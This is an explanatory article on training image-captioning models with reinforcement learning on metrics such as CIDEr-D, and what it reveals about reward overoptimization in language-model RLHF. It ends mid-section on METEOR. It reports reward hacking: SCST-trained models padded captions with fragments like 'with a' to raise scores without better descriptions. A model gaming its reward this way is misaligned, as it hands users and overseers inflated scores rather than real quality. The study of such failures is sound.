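# Reinforcement learning on captioning metrics and what it shows about reward overoptimization

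## How is a captioning model trained on its own score?

Image captioning is the task of describing a picture in a sentence. Since the mid-2010s, neural networks have written the captions, and researchers have ranked the networks by captioning metrics. These are automatic scores, most of which compare a machine's caption with captions that people wrote for the same picture. From 2015 on, some groups also used the metrics for training. They had a network write captions, scored each one, and used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the high-scoring captions more likely. Scores rose substantially, but many of the models also produced more captions that broke off mid-phrase, repeated themselves or mentioned things that were not in the picture.

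The episode matters beyond captioning because large language models now go through similar training. Their answers are scored by a reward model, a program that imitates people's preferences and judges in their place. If training optimizes that score too far, the answers can get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call reward overoptimization. Captioning is a useful setting for studying this problem because it is small and takes little compute, and anyone can read the scoring formula and check a caption against its picture.

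### Pictures, references and metrics

Most captioning research aims to produce a sentence that could replace the picture, for instance for a reader who cannot see it. A newspaper caption instead adds to a picture the reader can see. Even when the purpose is fixed, a picture has no single right caption. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a photograph with several valid captions that have no content word in common, which is a difficulty for any score that compares sentences.

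The usual remedy is to collect several human captions per picture. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) did this in *Microsoft COCO Captions* for COCO, the dataset used in most of the experiments that follow. Its photographs come from Flickr searches for pairs of objects from 80 categories and for types of scene, so a typical picture contains several things. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, wrote the captions. They were told to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, to leave out unimportant details, and not to name people or guess what they might say. Each picture got five reference captions, and 5,000 of the test pictures got forty. Chen and colleagues kept the test references private and ran a server that scored the captions researchers submitted.

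Five metrics have dominated the field. All of them use only the text, and several count n-grams (runs of n consecutive words).

- BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures what share of a caption's n-grams also occur in the references. It marks down captions that are too short.
- METEOR pairs up the words of the caption with those of a reference, accepting synonyms, shared stems and paraphrases. The score falls when the matched words lie in scattered pieces.
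- ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that caption and reference share in the same order, gaps allowed.
- CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed for captions, compares n-grams after giving more weight to those that are rare in the dataset, so that "giraffe" counts for more than "a". The COCO server uses a variant, CIDEr-D, with added safeguards against gaming.
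- SPICE, from Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, uses a parser to turn the sentences into lists of objects, attributes and relations, and measures how far the lists overlap.

Chen and colleagues say an automatic metric is gamed when it gives a high score to a sentence that people judge to be poor. Metrics based on word overlap are easy to game. Anderson and colleagues compare two real COCO captions, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". The pictures have almost nothing in common, but the captions score as similar on every n-gram metric because both contain the phrase "standing on top of a".

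Anderson and colleagues tested how well the metrics track human opinion, using the fifteen entries to the 2015 COCO captioning challenge and a set of human captions. They correlated each metric's scores with the share of captions that judges rated as good as a human one or better. The correlation was 0.05 for BLEU-4 (BLEU with n-grams of up to four words), 0.43 for CIDEr, 0.53 for METEOR and 0.88 for SPICE. A decade later, the five older metrics still dominated the literature. Berger and colleagues tested them on several sets of human ratings and found that all five agreed with people less well than newer scores did. On one expert-rated set, the correlation was 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.56 for Polos, a score learned from human ratings.

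### Cross-entropy training and two complaints about it

A typical captioning model of the period had two networks. The first turned the picture into a list of numbers. The second, a recurrent network, then wrote the caption from left to right, at each step giving each of the roughly 10,000 words in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

The standard way to train such a model is cross-entropy training. The model receives a picture and the opening words of a human caption, and training raises the probability it gives to the word the human wrote next. For a reference caption with words w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss is

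L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, image)

where θ stands for the network's parameters and the sum runs over the positions in the caption. The loss is small when the model gives each human word a high probability.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described two problems with cross-entropy training. The first, which they named exposure bias, is that the model always continues a human's sentence during training but continues its own in use. One wrong word early on puts it in a position that never came up in training, and errors accumulate from there. The second is that cross-entropy scores one word at a time, whereas the metrics people report, such as BLEU or CIDEr, score the finished sentence.

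An obvious fix for exposure bias is to feed the model some of its own words during training. Researchers had already tried this, and it helped somewhat, but each target was still the word at the same position in the human caption. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a reference that reads "I took a long walk". If the model has produced "I took a walk", the next target is the fifth word of the reference, so training pushes the model to write "walk" again.

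The mismatch between loss and score is harder to repair. Cross-entropy training works because the loss changes smoothly with θ, so its gradient shows which way to adjust each parameter. A metric counts matching words, and a slight change in θ usually leaves the caption and its score the same. The score jumps when a larger change replaces a word, so it has no useful gradient for training.

### The policy gradient

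Reinforcement learning gets round this by averaging over captions. In its vocabulary the model is a policy, choosing a word is an action, and a reward r arrives once the sentence is complete. The reward here is the metric's score for that sentence. The aim is to make the expected reward as large as possible, or equivalently to make this loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = −E[r(w)] = −Σ p(w) r(w)

The sum runs over every possible caption w, and p(w) is the probability that the model writes it. The score r(w) of a given caption does not depend on θ at all. Only the probability does, and the probability is smooth. The gradient, the vector of slopes that training follows, is therefore

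∇L(θ) = −Σ r(w) ∇p(w)

Nobody can compute that sum directly, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows 10⁴⁰ captions of ten words. But ∇p(w) equals p(w) ∇log p(w), by the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, and with that substitution the sum becomes an average over captions the model itself produces:

∇L(θ) = −E[r(w) ∇log p(w)]

The expected reward is an average over captions, so the direction that raises it can be estimated from samples. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, samples a caption w from the model's probabilities, scores it with the metric to get a reward r(w), and uses r(w) ∇log p(w) as the estimate. The algorithm uses only the value of the score, so the metric can be any formula.

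The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Scores such as CIDEr are never negative, so each sampled caption becomes more likely, bad ones included, and the good ones pull ahead only over many samples. The cure is to subtract a reference value b, the baseline, from the reward:

∇L(θ) = −E[(r(w) − b) ∇log p(w)]

Captions that score above b now become more likely and those below it less likely. Subtracting b does not change the expected gradient, so it introduces no bias, and a well-chosen baseline reduces the noise. The subtracted term is E[b ∇log p(w)] = b Σ p(w) ∇log p(w) = b Σ ∇p(w) = b ∇Σ p(w). It equals zero because the probabilities of all captions sum to 1 for any θ, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The result holds as long as b does not depend on the sampled caption, though b may depend on the picture and even on θ.

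For a single word, REINFORCE is very similar to cross-entropy training. The network computes a raw score for each word just before it outputs probabilities. In cross-entropy training, the slope of the loss with respect to a word's raw score is the word's probability, minus 1 if it is the word the human wrote. In REINFORCE, the sampled word replaces the human's, and the slope is multiplied by r(w) − b. The model therefore trains on its own sentences as though they were reference captions, each weighted by how good it was, and the weight can be negative.

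### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues could not get a network with random initial parameters to converge in a reasonable time using REINFORCE alone. Such a network writes random words, so nearly all of its captions score close to zero and the reward gives it no direction. Their method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), starts from a competent model and extends reinforcement learning over the sentence a few words at a time.

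Training begins with several passes through the data using ordinary cross-entropy. Ranzato and colleagues show the benefit of this phase with perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step. Perplexity is about 10,000 for a random network and about 50 for a network trained this way on one of their datasets. In the next phase, the model still trains with cross-entropy on the start of each caption, but it samples the last two or three words itself and trains on them with REINFORCE, using the score of the whole sentence as the reward. After more passes, the sampled part grows by another two or three words, and this repeats until REINFORCE covers the entire caption. A small linear model provides the baseline by learning to predict the reward from the network's internal state.

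On COCO, with BLEU as the reward, MIXER raised BLEU-4 modestly, from 27.8 to 29.16. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) got poor results when they tried MIXER on CIDEr or SPICE, and found it very sensitive to the schedule and the learning rate. They also objected that MIXER credits every word with the reward of the whole sentence. Their own method estimated each word's value separately by finishing the sentence several times from that point and averaging the scores. They still started with cross-entropy training but dropped the gradual handover from it to reinforcement learning.

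### Self-critical sequence training

The method that became standard is simpler than either. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) used the score the model already gets as the baseline. Their algorithm, SCST, works as follows.

1. Train the model with cross-entropy and keep the version with the best CIDEr score on held-out pictures.
2. For a training picture, let the model write its greedy caption, taking the most probable word at every step. Score it against the references with CIDEr-D. This score is the baseline.
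3. Let the model write a second caption for the same picture by drawing each word at random according to its probability, and score that too.
4. Subtract the greedy score from the sampled score. If the difference is positive, make the words of the sampled caption more likely; if it is negative, make them less likely.
5. Repeat over the training set, at a tenth of the initial learning rate of the first stage.

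The greedy caption's score is a valid baseline because it depends on the picture and θ but not on the random draw. Computing it takes one extra run of the network and doesn't require a second model to predict rewards. Training raises a sampled caption's probability only if it scores higher than the greedy caption, which is the one a user would get.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a picture shows a dog with a frisbee. The greedy caption, "a dog playing with a ball", scores 0.9, and the sampled caption, "a dog catching a frisbee", scores 1.2, a difference of 0.3. For the last word of the sample, suppose the model gave "frisbee" a probability of 0.20, "ball" 0.50, and all other words together 0.30. The slope for "frisbee" is 0.3 × (0.20 − 1) = −0.24, and for "ball" it is 0.3 × 0.50 = +0.15. Training moves against the slope, so it raises the raw score of "frisbee" and lowers that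 of "ball". With a step size of 1, which is far larger than in real training, applied directly to the raw scores and the remaining words treated as one, the probability of "frisbee" rises from 0.20 to about 0.27 and that of "ball" falls from 0.50 to about 0.45.

The same factor of 0.3 applies to "a", "dog" and "catching". Had the sampled caption scored 0.6, the factor would have been −0.3, and "frisbee" would have lost probability along with the other words, even if it was accurate. This misassigned credit averages out over many samples. Rennie and colleagues tried a word-by-word baseline, which would have assigned credit more finely, but saw no significant gain on COCO. They also found that MIXER's gradual transition was unnecessary on COCO once the model had been pretrained with cross-entropy. They did have to correct how the end-of-sentence marker was handled before CIDEr training produced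 sound captions.

### What the scores gained

Rennie and colleagues ran their main comparison on a simple model that receives the image as a single list of numbers. All reinforcement learning runs used CIDEr as the reward, and all captions were decoded greedily. Papers usually multiply these scores by 100, so a CIDEr of 1.063 appears as 106.3.

| Training | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
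| Cross-entropy | 90.9 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| MIXER without a baseline | 101.9 | 24.9 | 53.8 | 30.9 |
| MIXER | 104.9 | 25.4 | 54.3 | 31.7 |
| SCST | 106.3 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 31.9 |

SCST gained 15.4 CIDEr points over cross-entropy training. The crudest version of training on the metric gained 11 of those points, so most of the improvement came from training on the metric, and the rest came from the choice of baseline. The other three metrics also rose, though none of them was the reward, which is some evidence that the model was not merely exploiting a quirk of CIDEr. This evidence is limited because all four metrics reward captions for sharing wording with the same references.

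The result that drew attention came from the COCO server, where an ensemble of four stronger models scored 114.7 after SCST. The best earlier entry had scored 104.9 (by coincidence, the same as MIXER's score in the table). The models in the ensemble could attend to different regions of the picture as they wrote, so this comparison mixes a new training method with a different architecture. A single attention model in the same paper gives a cleaner comparison, with its score rising from 99.0 to 111.3.

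Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for every test picture and scored it on the server as if a machine had written it. These captions scored 85.4 on CIDEr-D against five references, 29 points below the SCST ensemble on the same server. Nobody concluded that the machine described pictures better than people did. Liu and colleagues noted that the winners of the 2015 challenge had already outscored humans on the standard metrics, although humans remained much better at the task. People lose points because each person words a caption in their own way, which reduces overlap with the references, while a model can settle on the most commonly shared wording.

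Rennie and colleagues judged the captions themselves only by looking at examples. They thought the SCST attention models were clearly better on unusual pictures from outside COCO, such as one of a red car in water. On ordinary COCO pictures, where they had measured the gains, they found the captions from all their systems "qualitatively similar".

### Proxy rewards and overoptimization

CIDEr is a proxy reward, a measurable score that a model trains on in place of what people want, which is a true, fluent and useful description. The formula measures weighted overlap with five sentences.

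Liu and colleagues say that captions people consider good should score high on a metric, and that captions with high scores should be ones people consider good. A metric can meet the first requirement and fail the second. This matters little when the metric is only used to rank finished systems, because those systems write more or less normal sentences. But reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores high, including sentences that no person or earlier model would have written. Correlation studies on existing captions don't show whether the metric agrees with human judgment on such sentences. When Anderson and colleagues introduced SPICE, they warned that algorithms tuned to a metric may score high without producing captions that people judge to be good.

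Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task better. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a paper on replacing human feedback with AI feedback, uses the term for a model that drifts into language that scores high but is poor or unnatural. Reward overoptimization means training so hard on a proxy reward that the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) connect it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define overoptimization more strictly, as the regime in which a higher proxy reward means a strictly lower true reward.

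Many authors use "reward hacking" and "overoptimization" interchangeably, but the two call for different evidence. A few absurd captions with high scores are enough to demonstrate reward hacking, which may occur in small ways while the captions improve overall. Demonstrating overoptimization requires measuring true quality at several points in training and showing that it peaks and then declines.

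### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

For most tasks given to a language model, such as answering a question or drafting a letter, no formula like CIDEr exists. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a scoring function from people's choices instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these by supervised training. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. For each pair of answers, its loss is −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and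 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer gets a clearly higher number. Finally, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and PPO, a policy gradient method that keeps each update small, made high-scoring answers more likely. To limit overoptimization, the researchers also subtracted from the reward a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned starting model.

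That penalty rests on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model. For each answer y that the trained model π writes to a prompt x, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability now and its probability under the starting model π₀, and average:

KL = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

If the two models are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. If training has removed half of the starting model's probability and doubled the rest, every ratio is 2 and the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. The simplest form of InstructGPT's training maximises the reward minus β times this log-ratio, where the constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Aouad and colleagues express the same idea as a constraint, maximising the expected proxy reward while keeping the divergence below a limit K. Gao and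 colleagues use the divergence to measure how far a model has moved from its start, and plot reward against that distance.

RLHF is now one of several stages in training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The book describes the RLHF reward as at best a proxy, which should be optimized with some form of restraint.

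The outline matches SCST closely. Both methods start from a model trained on human examples, sample its own output, score whole outputs with a proxy, and update the model with a policy gradient. SCST's reward, CIDEr, is a fixed formula that needs human references for every training picture, while a reward model is a trained network that makes errors of its own but can score any answer to any prompt. The version of SCST that Rennie and colleagues published has no KL penalty, so only the small learning rate and the decision when to stop keep the model near its starting point.

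Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, applied a later method, developed for language models, to captioning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several captions for each picture, five in these experiments, and uses their average score as the baseline. It also limits the size of each update and adds a KL penalty. On COCO, with CIDEr as the reward and a small model, CIDEr was 84.3 after cross-entropy training, 97.6 with SCST and 100.0 with GRPO. SPICE was 16.4 both before and after SCST, and 17.1 with GRPO. On Flickr8k, a dataset of only 8,000 pictures, SCST raised CIDEr from 34.2 to 36.6 but lowered METEOR from 17.2 to 16.4 and SPICE from 10.9 to 10.6, while GRPO raised all three. Liang also found that scores on held-out pictures occasionally collapsed during SCST training. The lack of a KL penalty may be one reason, but GRPO also changed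 the baseline, the number of samples and the size of the updates, so the comparison cannot isolate the penalty's effect.

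## Why did captions trained on CIDEr end in "with a"?

One captioning model trained with SCST produced the caption "a tall building with a clock tower with a" for a COCO picture. The caption scored 160.1 on CIDEr, while models of this kind averaged a little over 100. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, trained the model and found that 46.4% of its captions ended in a fragment such as "with a", "on a" or "of a". None of its captions ended this way before reinforcement learning, when it had been trained only with cross-entropy.

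This happened even though CIDEr-D has safeguards against gaming and "Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning" had already reported the problem and a fix. The CIDEr-D formula explains how the fragments got past the safeguards.

### The CIDEr-D formula

CIDEr-D compares a caption c with the m references s₁, …, sₘ for the same picture. It does this separately for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four. For each length n, it turns a sentence into a vector gₙ, a list with one number for every n-gram in the dataset. The number for an n-gram k is

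(count of k in the sentence / number of n-grams in the sentence) × log(|I| / |Iₖ|)

where |I| is the number of pictures in the dataset and |Iₖ| is the number whose references contain k. An n-gram that occurs in the references for every picture gets a weight of log 1 = 0, and one that occurs for only a few pictures gets a large weight. The score for length n is

CIDEr-Dₙ = (10/m) Σⱼ exp(−(l(c) − l(sⱼ))² / 2σ²) × [min(gₙ(c), gₙ(sⱼ)) · gₙ(sⱼ)] / (‖gₙ(c)‖ ‖gₙ(sⱼ)‖)

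and the final CIDEr-D score is the average for n = 1 to 4.

Without the "min", the fraction would be the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when the sentences use the same n-grams in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. The numerator multiplies the two weights of each shared n-gram and adds up the results. The denominator contains the norm ‖gₙ(c)‖, the square root of the sum of the caption's squared weights. A caption n-gram that isn't in the reference raises the norm but not the numerator, so it lowers the score.

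The "min" clips the credit for repeated n-grams. If a caption contains an n-gram three times and the reference contains it once, the caption gets credit for one occurrence, but all three count in its norm.

The exponential is the Gaussian length penalty, in which l is the number of words and σ is 6. A caption loses 5% of its score against a reference if their lengths differ by two words, 39% if they differ by six, and 86% if they differ by twelve. The factor of 10 brings the numbers closer to those of other metrics. A caption identical to all its references would score 10, which papers would print as 1,000.

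Vedantam and colleagues added the last two terms because they expected people to optimize systems for the metric. They had noticed that plain CIDEr sometimes gave higher scores to long sentences that repeated high-confidence words, so they added the length penalty. A system could still repeat those words until it reached the right length, so they also added clipping. They stopped reducing words to their stems so that the wrong form of a word would no longer count as a match. The new version ranked captions almost the same way as the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

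Both terms are aimed at repetition. A fragment such as "with a" need not repeat anything, and it adds only two words.

### A worked example

Take an invented dataset of 1,024 pictures and look only at pairs of words, the n = 2 part of the score. One picture has two references, "a dog with a ball on a beach" and "a dog on a beach with a frisbee". Suppose "on a" and "with a" each occur in the references for half of all pictures, and every other pair here for 32 pictures. With logarithms to base 2, the two common pairs have a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 5. (The base of the logarithm cancels out of the fraction. So does the division by the number of n-grams, if the clipping is applied to the counts.)

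The caption "a dog on a beach" has four pairs, and its norm is √(25 + 25 + 1 + 25) = √76. Each reference has five pairs of weight 5 and two of weight 1, so its norm is √127. The caption shares three pairs with the first reference and all four with the second, so the numerators of the two cosines are 51 and 76. The cosines average 0.646. The caption is three words shorter than the references, which multiplies the score by 0.882. Scaling by 10 gives 5.70.

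Adding "with a" to the caption creates two new pairs, "beach with" and "with a". Of these, the first reference contains only "with a", so its numerator rises by 1, while the second contains both, so its numerator rises by 26. The caption's norm grows to √102, and the average cosine rises to 0.677. The caption is now one word shorter than the references, so the length factor rises to 0.986 and the score to 6.67. Most of the increase comes from the smaller length penalty, even though the penalty was meant to discourage padding.

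Adding the end-of-sentence marker to the captions and references before scoring makes CIDEr count it as a word. Each sentence then has one more pair, its last word and the marker. The pair "beach" plus marker has a weight of, say, 5, and the first reference contains it. But people almost never end a caption with "a", so the pair "a" plus marker gets a weight of 10, the same as a pair seen for only one picture. Neither reference contains this pair, and it raises the norm of the padded caption from √102 to √202.

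| Caption | Marker not counted | Marker counted |
|---|---|---|
| a dog on a beach | 5.70 | 5.41 |
| a dog on a beach with a | 6.67 | 4.33 |
| a dog on a beach with a stick | 6.06 | 5.07 |
| a dog on a beach with a frisbee | 7.05 | 6.71 |

The table also shows why the fragments stop where they do. When the marker does not count, a caption that names the wrong object scores lower than one that names none, because "a stick" is a heavily weighted pair that matches nothing. With these numbers, finishing the phrase raises the average score only if the model has at least a 62% chance of choosing an object that a reference mentions. Below that, the best caption breaks off after "a". When the marker counts, the broken caption scores lowest of the four, and a model unsure of the object does best to stop at "beach".

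Weighting by rarity does little to deter fragments. Suppose a caption gains one n-gram of weight w, and a share p of the references contain it. The average numerator A rises by pw² and the squared norm of the caption by w². If the references all have the same norm, the score rises whenever p exceeds A / (2‖g(c)‖²). As long as no n-gram repeats, A cannot exceed ‖g(c)‖², so adding an n-gram that occurs in more than half of the references always raises the score. If the caption matches its references poorly, a smaller share is enough. Few n-grams meet this condition as often as those made of function words.

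The fragment also forms a new word pair with the last word of the caption, which can lower the score. If neither reference had contained "beach with", the padded caption would have scored 5.59 on pairs, slightly less than the caption without the fragment.

The same weighting makes the fix work. The marker alone has a weight of zero because every reference ends with it, so it affects the score only in combination with the words before it. If the pair "a" plus marker had a weight of 5 like the others, the padded caption would still score slightly higher, at 5.47 against 5.41.

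*The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) notes that SCST gives every token in a sampled caption, including the end marker, equal credit. So when a sampled caption ending in "with a" scores higher than the greedy one, training also raises the probability of stopping after "a".

### Counting the end marker

Rennie and colleagues found the fragments while developing SCST and described them in an appendix. Although they were optimizing CIDEr-D with both safeguards in place, "with a" and "and a" still accounted for most of the gains. They wrote that counting the end marker as a word "completely resolved this issue", but they gave no figures.

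*Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) reports the same problem in video captioning models, which produced captions such as "a woman is talking to a". According to the paper, the models had difficulty predicting the end marker, while pairs such as "to a" were common in the references and so influenced the reward. It says that adding the marker to the references when computing CIDEr "substantially prevents" incomplete sentences, a more cautious claim than Rennie and colleagues make.

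Vedantam and colleagues expected gaming and guarded against the form they had seen. They measured their correlation of 0.94 on existing captions, and training with SCST exposed a weakness that those captions had not.

### How much of the gain came from fragments

Guo and colleagues measured how the fragments affected the captions' scores. They trained two models with SCST, one plain and one with attention. The plain model gave 46.4% of its captions bad endings, and the attention model 43.7%. They then cut the endings off and scored the captions again.

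| Training | CIDEr, plain model | CIDEr, attention model | METEOR, attention model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.8 | 95.1 | 24.8 |
| SCST | 101.8 | 105.7 | 25.2 |
| SCST, bad endings cut | 96.1 | 100.8 | 24.1 |
| With trigram constraint | 95.1 | 100.4 | 25.0 |
| With 4-gram constraint | 96.7 | 102.0 | 25.6 |
| With language-model constraint | 99.4 | 105.9 | 25.4 |

SCST had raised the attention model's CIDEr by 10.6 points, but the model lost 4.9 of those points when the endings were eliminated. The plain model lost 5.7 of its 12.0-point gain. So nearly half of each model's apparent improvement came from words that carry no information.

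The fragments raised the other metrics too. Cutting them lowered the attention model's BLEU-4 from 32.3 to 30.8 and its ROUGE-L from 53.8 to 53.1. Its METEOR fell to 24.1, below the 24.8 it had before reinforcement learning.

Guo and colleagues tested the attention model on the COCO test server with the forty references per picture. It scored 109.3 on CIDEr, and 72.7% of its captions had bad endings. Guo and colleagues do not explain why the share was so much higher there. The number of references cannot be the reason, because the model generates its captions without using the references.

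### Restricting the choice of words

Guo and colleagues kept the same reward but restricted which words the model could choose during training. They listed every sequence of three or four words that occurred at least five times in the COCO training captions. The model could sample only words that completed a listed sequence. In the 4-gram version, each new word had to form one with the three words before it. This reduced the average number of choices at each step from more than 9,000 to 56. Human captions rarely end in "with a", so the list prevents the model from ending there.

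The second change was to sample ten captions for each picture and train only on the one with the highest reward. Together, the two changes nearly doubled training speed and eliminated the bad endings.

With the 4-gram constraint, the attention model scored 102.0, slightly above the 100.8 that the SCST model scored after its endings were cut. The trigram version scored slightly below the trimmed SCST captions. A list of short sequences doesn't account for words further back in the sentence, and it also rules out unusual but correct wording.

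In response to a reviewer's comments, Guo and colleagues tried a small neural language model in place of the list. They trained it on the COCO captions, without the images, to predict each word from all the words before it. The captioning model could then choose only words that the language model gave at least a minimum probability. This minimum was 0.00005 for the first word and doubled with each word, reaching about 0.026 by the tenth. With this constraint, the attention model produced no bad endings and scored 105.9, the same as the SCST model. On the test server, it scored 104.3, five points below the SCST model, whose captions did have bad endings.

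Ten volunteers compared captions for 200 test pictures, each shown with one caption from the SCST attention model and one from the 4-gram version, in random order. Each picture received at least five judgments. The volunteers preferred the 4-gram caption 400 times and the SCST caption 251 times, and rated the two about equal 349 times, although the SCST model had the higher CIDEr score, 105.7 to 102.0. The preference is clear but smaller than one might expect given that more than two in five of the SCST captions broke off. Some of the ties may be cases where both captions were bad. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of cleaner endings from that of training on the best of ten samples. The 4-gram model also copied less from the training set, where about 78% of its captions did not appear, compared with 59% for SCST.

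### Did the public code leave the marker out?

SCST gave Guo and colleagues 46% bad endings, which should not have happened if counting the end marker had completely solved the problem. An obvious suspicion is that their code did not count the marker. They had built on *self-critical.pytorch*, a widely used public implementation of SCST by ruotianluo.

That code did count the marker in the reward. An early version survives in *Medical Image Caption*, an adaptation for medical images. Before scoring a caption, it copies the number of each word into a string and stops only after copying the 0 that stands for the end. It does the same to the references, so the marker enters the score as one more word. Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi inspected a later version in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token* (2023) and also classified it as counting the marker.

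The bad endings probably came from what Guo and colleagues built on top of the public code, or from how they prepared its data. CIDEr-D uses the marker both in the reward itself and in the table of n-gram weights, which a separate script computes before training. Hu and colleagues tried all four combinations of including and omitting it. They found no bad endings when the marker was in both places, but the fragments returned when it was missing from either or both. A single mismatch between the script and the reward would therefore have been enough to cause them.

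Hu and colleagues trained a Transformer, a newer type of network, from four random starting points, each time with and without the marker. Without it, the share of bad endings rose during training and levelled off at about half, close to what Guo and colleagues had reported for older networks. In nine out of ten cases, the last word was "a". So the marker was probably missing somewhere in the 2018 experiments, although nothing published shows where. If so, the results of Guo and colleagues are good evidence of what SCST does without the fix, but they don't suggest that the fix fails.

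Even with the same images, network and training algorithm, a model may or may not learn to finish its sentences, depending on whether the scoring code includes the end-of-sentence token and does so consistently.

### Why the fault persisted

Hu and colleagues' experiments also show why not everyone adopted a known fix. Their four runs had the following average CIDEr-D scores on the test images.

| SCST reward | CIDEr-D | Bad endings |
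|---|---|---|
| Marker counted | 128.9 | none |
| Marker left out | 130.9 | 49.6% |
| Marker left out, endings cut | 127.3 | none |

The models trained without the marker scored two points higher than those trained with it, and one of them led by 4.3 on the validation pictures. With the fragments removed from their captions, they scored lower than the models trained with the marker. Omitting the marker had therefore also made the rest of the caption slightly worse by the same metric.

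Standard evaluation does not penalize the fragments, so a research group that corrects its reward loses points in published comparisons. The loss can be larger than a year's gain from better network design. Hu and colleagues give 129.6 and 131.4 as the best scores of 2019 and 2020, a difference of 1.8 points. When they retrained the 2019 system, AoANet, without the marker, its test score rose by 3.4 points, from 127.6 to 131.0.

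They also checked 25 captioning systems published between 2018 and 2022, mostly by reading the code. Twelve counted the marker, eight left it out, and five could not be classified. The eight that left it out all dated from 2020 or later. A few sample captions in a paper would not have revealed the problem, since such a model ends about half its captions normally. Some groups may have known about the fragments and kept them for the score. Others may have copied code that gave good results.

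Changes to the metric did not help, because they dealt with other faults. *CIDEr-R* (2021), for example, relaxes the length penalty for long references and adds a penalty for repetition. Hu and colleagues point out that none of the proposed alternatives to CIDEr, including CIDEr-R, addressed the end marker.

Hu and colleagues released a software library, *SacreEOS*, to help researchers disclose which setting they used. It produces a short signature to print beside a system's scores, stating how the reward was computed, including whether the end marker counted. In the library's demonstration, a small model produced 531 bad endings when trained without the marker and none when trained with it. The library supports both settings and has no default, because Hu and colleagues did not think it was their place to decide which was correct when so much published work used each.

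## Why did other metrics produce repetition and nonsense?

Researchers also used other metrics as rewards, and most did more damage than CIDEr. Rennie and colleagues used SCST to train a separate version of the simple model from their main comparison for each of four metrics, then scored every version on all four.

| Training | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.9 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 28.6 |
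| On CIDEr | 106.3 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 31.9 |
| On BLEU | 94.4 | 24.6 | 53.9 | 33.2 |
| On ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| On METEOR | 80.5 | 25.9 | 51.3 | 25.3 |

Each metric reached its highest value in the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr, BLEU or ROUGE-L also raised the other three scores, but training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points and lowered the other three, with CIDEr falling by more than ten points. The model trained on CIDEr came within 0.4 points of the METEOR-trained model's METEOR score without lowering any other score.

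A table like this can help detect reward overoptimization without human raters, using only a second scoring formula. If a model describes pictures better, all its scores should rise, because its captions should overlap more with the references however the overlap is counted. But if the model is exploiting a quirk of one formula, a formula without that quirk will usually show no gain, or a loss.

The check misses any flaw that the metrics share. Captions ending in "with a" scored higher on all four metrics, so a table of scores would not have revealed the problem. Metrics also often diverge slightly in healthy runs. When Liu and colleagues trained on CIDEr, their CIDEr score on the COCO server rose from 94.7 to 99.5 while METEOR fell from 25.1 to 24.9.

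Rennie and colleagues also tried training on several metrics at once, but this did no better overall than training on CIDEr alone. Adding models trained on BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR to their ensemble did not help either. The researchers could not raise the other scores substantially without a larger loss in CIDEr.

### METEOR and the value of extra words

METEOR rests on precision, P, the share of the caption's words that have a match in the reference, and recall, R, the share of the reference's words that have a match in the caption. Denkowski and Lavie (2011), in *Meteor 1.3*, combine the two and then reduce the result if the matches are scattered:

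score = [P·R / (αP + (1 − α)R)] × [1 − γ(ch/m)^β]

Here m is the number of matched words and ch is the number of unbroken runs they form. Denkowski and Lavie chose the constants that made the score agree best with human rankings of translations. For English these were α = 0.85, β = 0.20 and γ = 0.60. The value of α means that recall gets 85% of the weight. (The full metric also gives less weight to words such as "the" and only partial credit for synonyms and paraphrases.)

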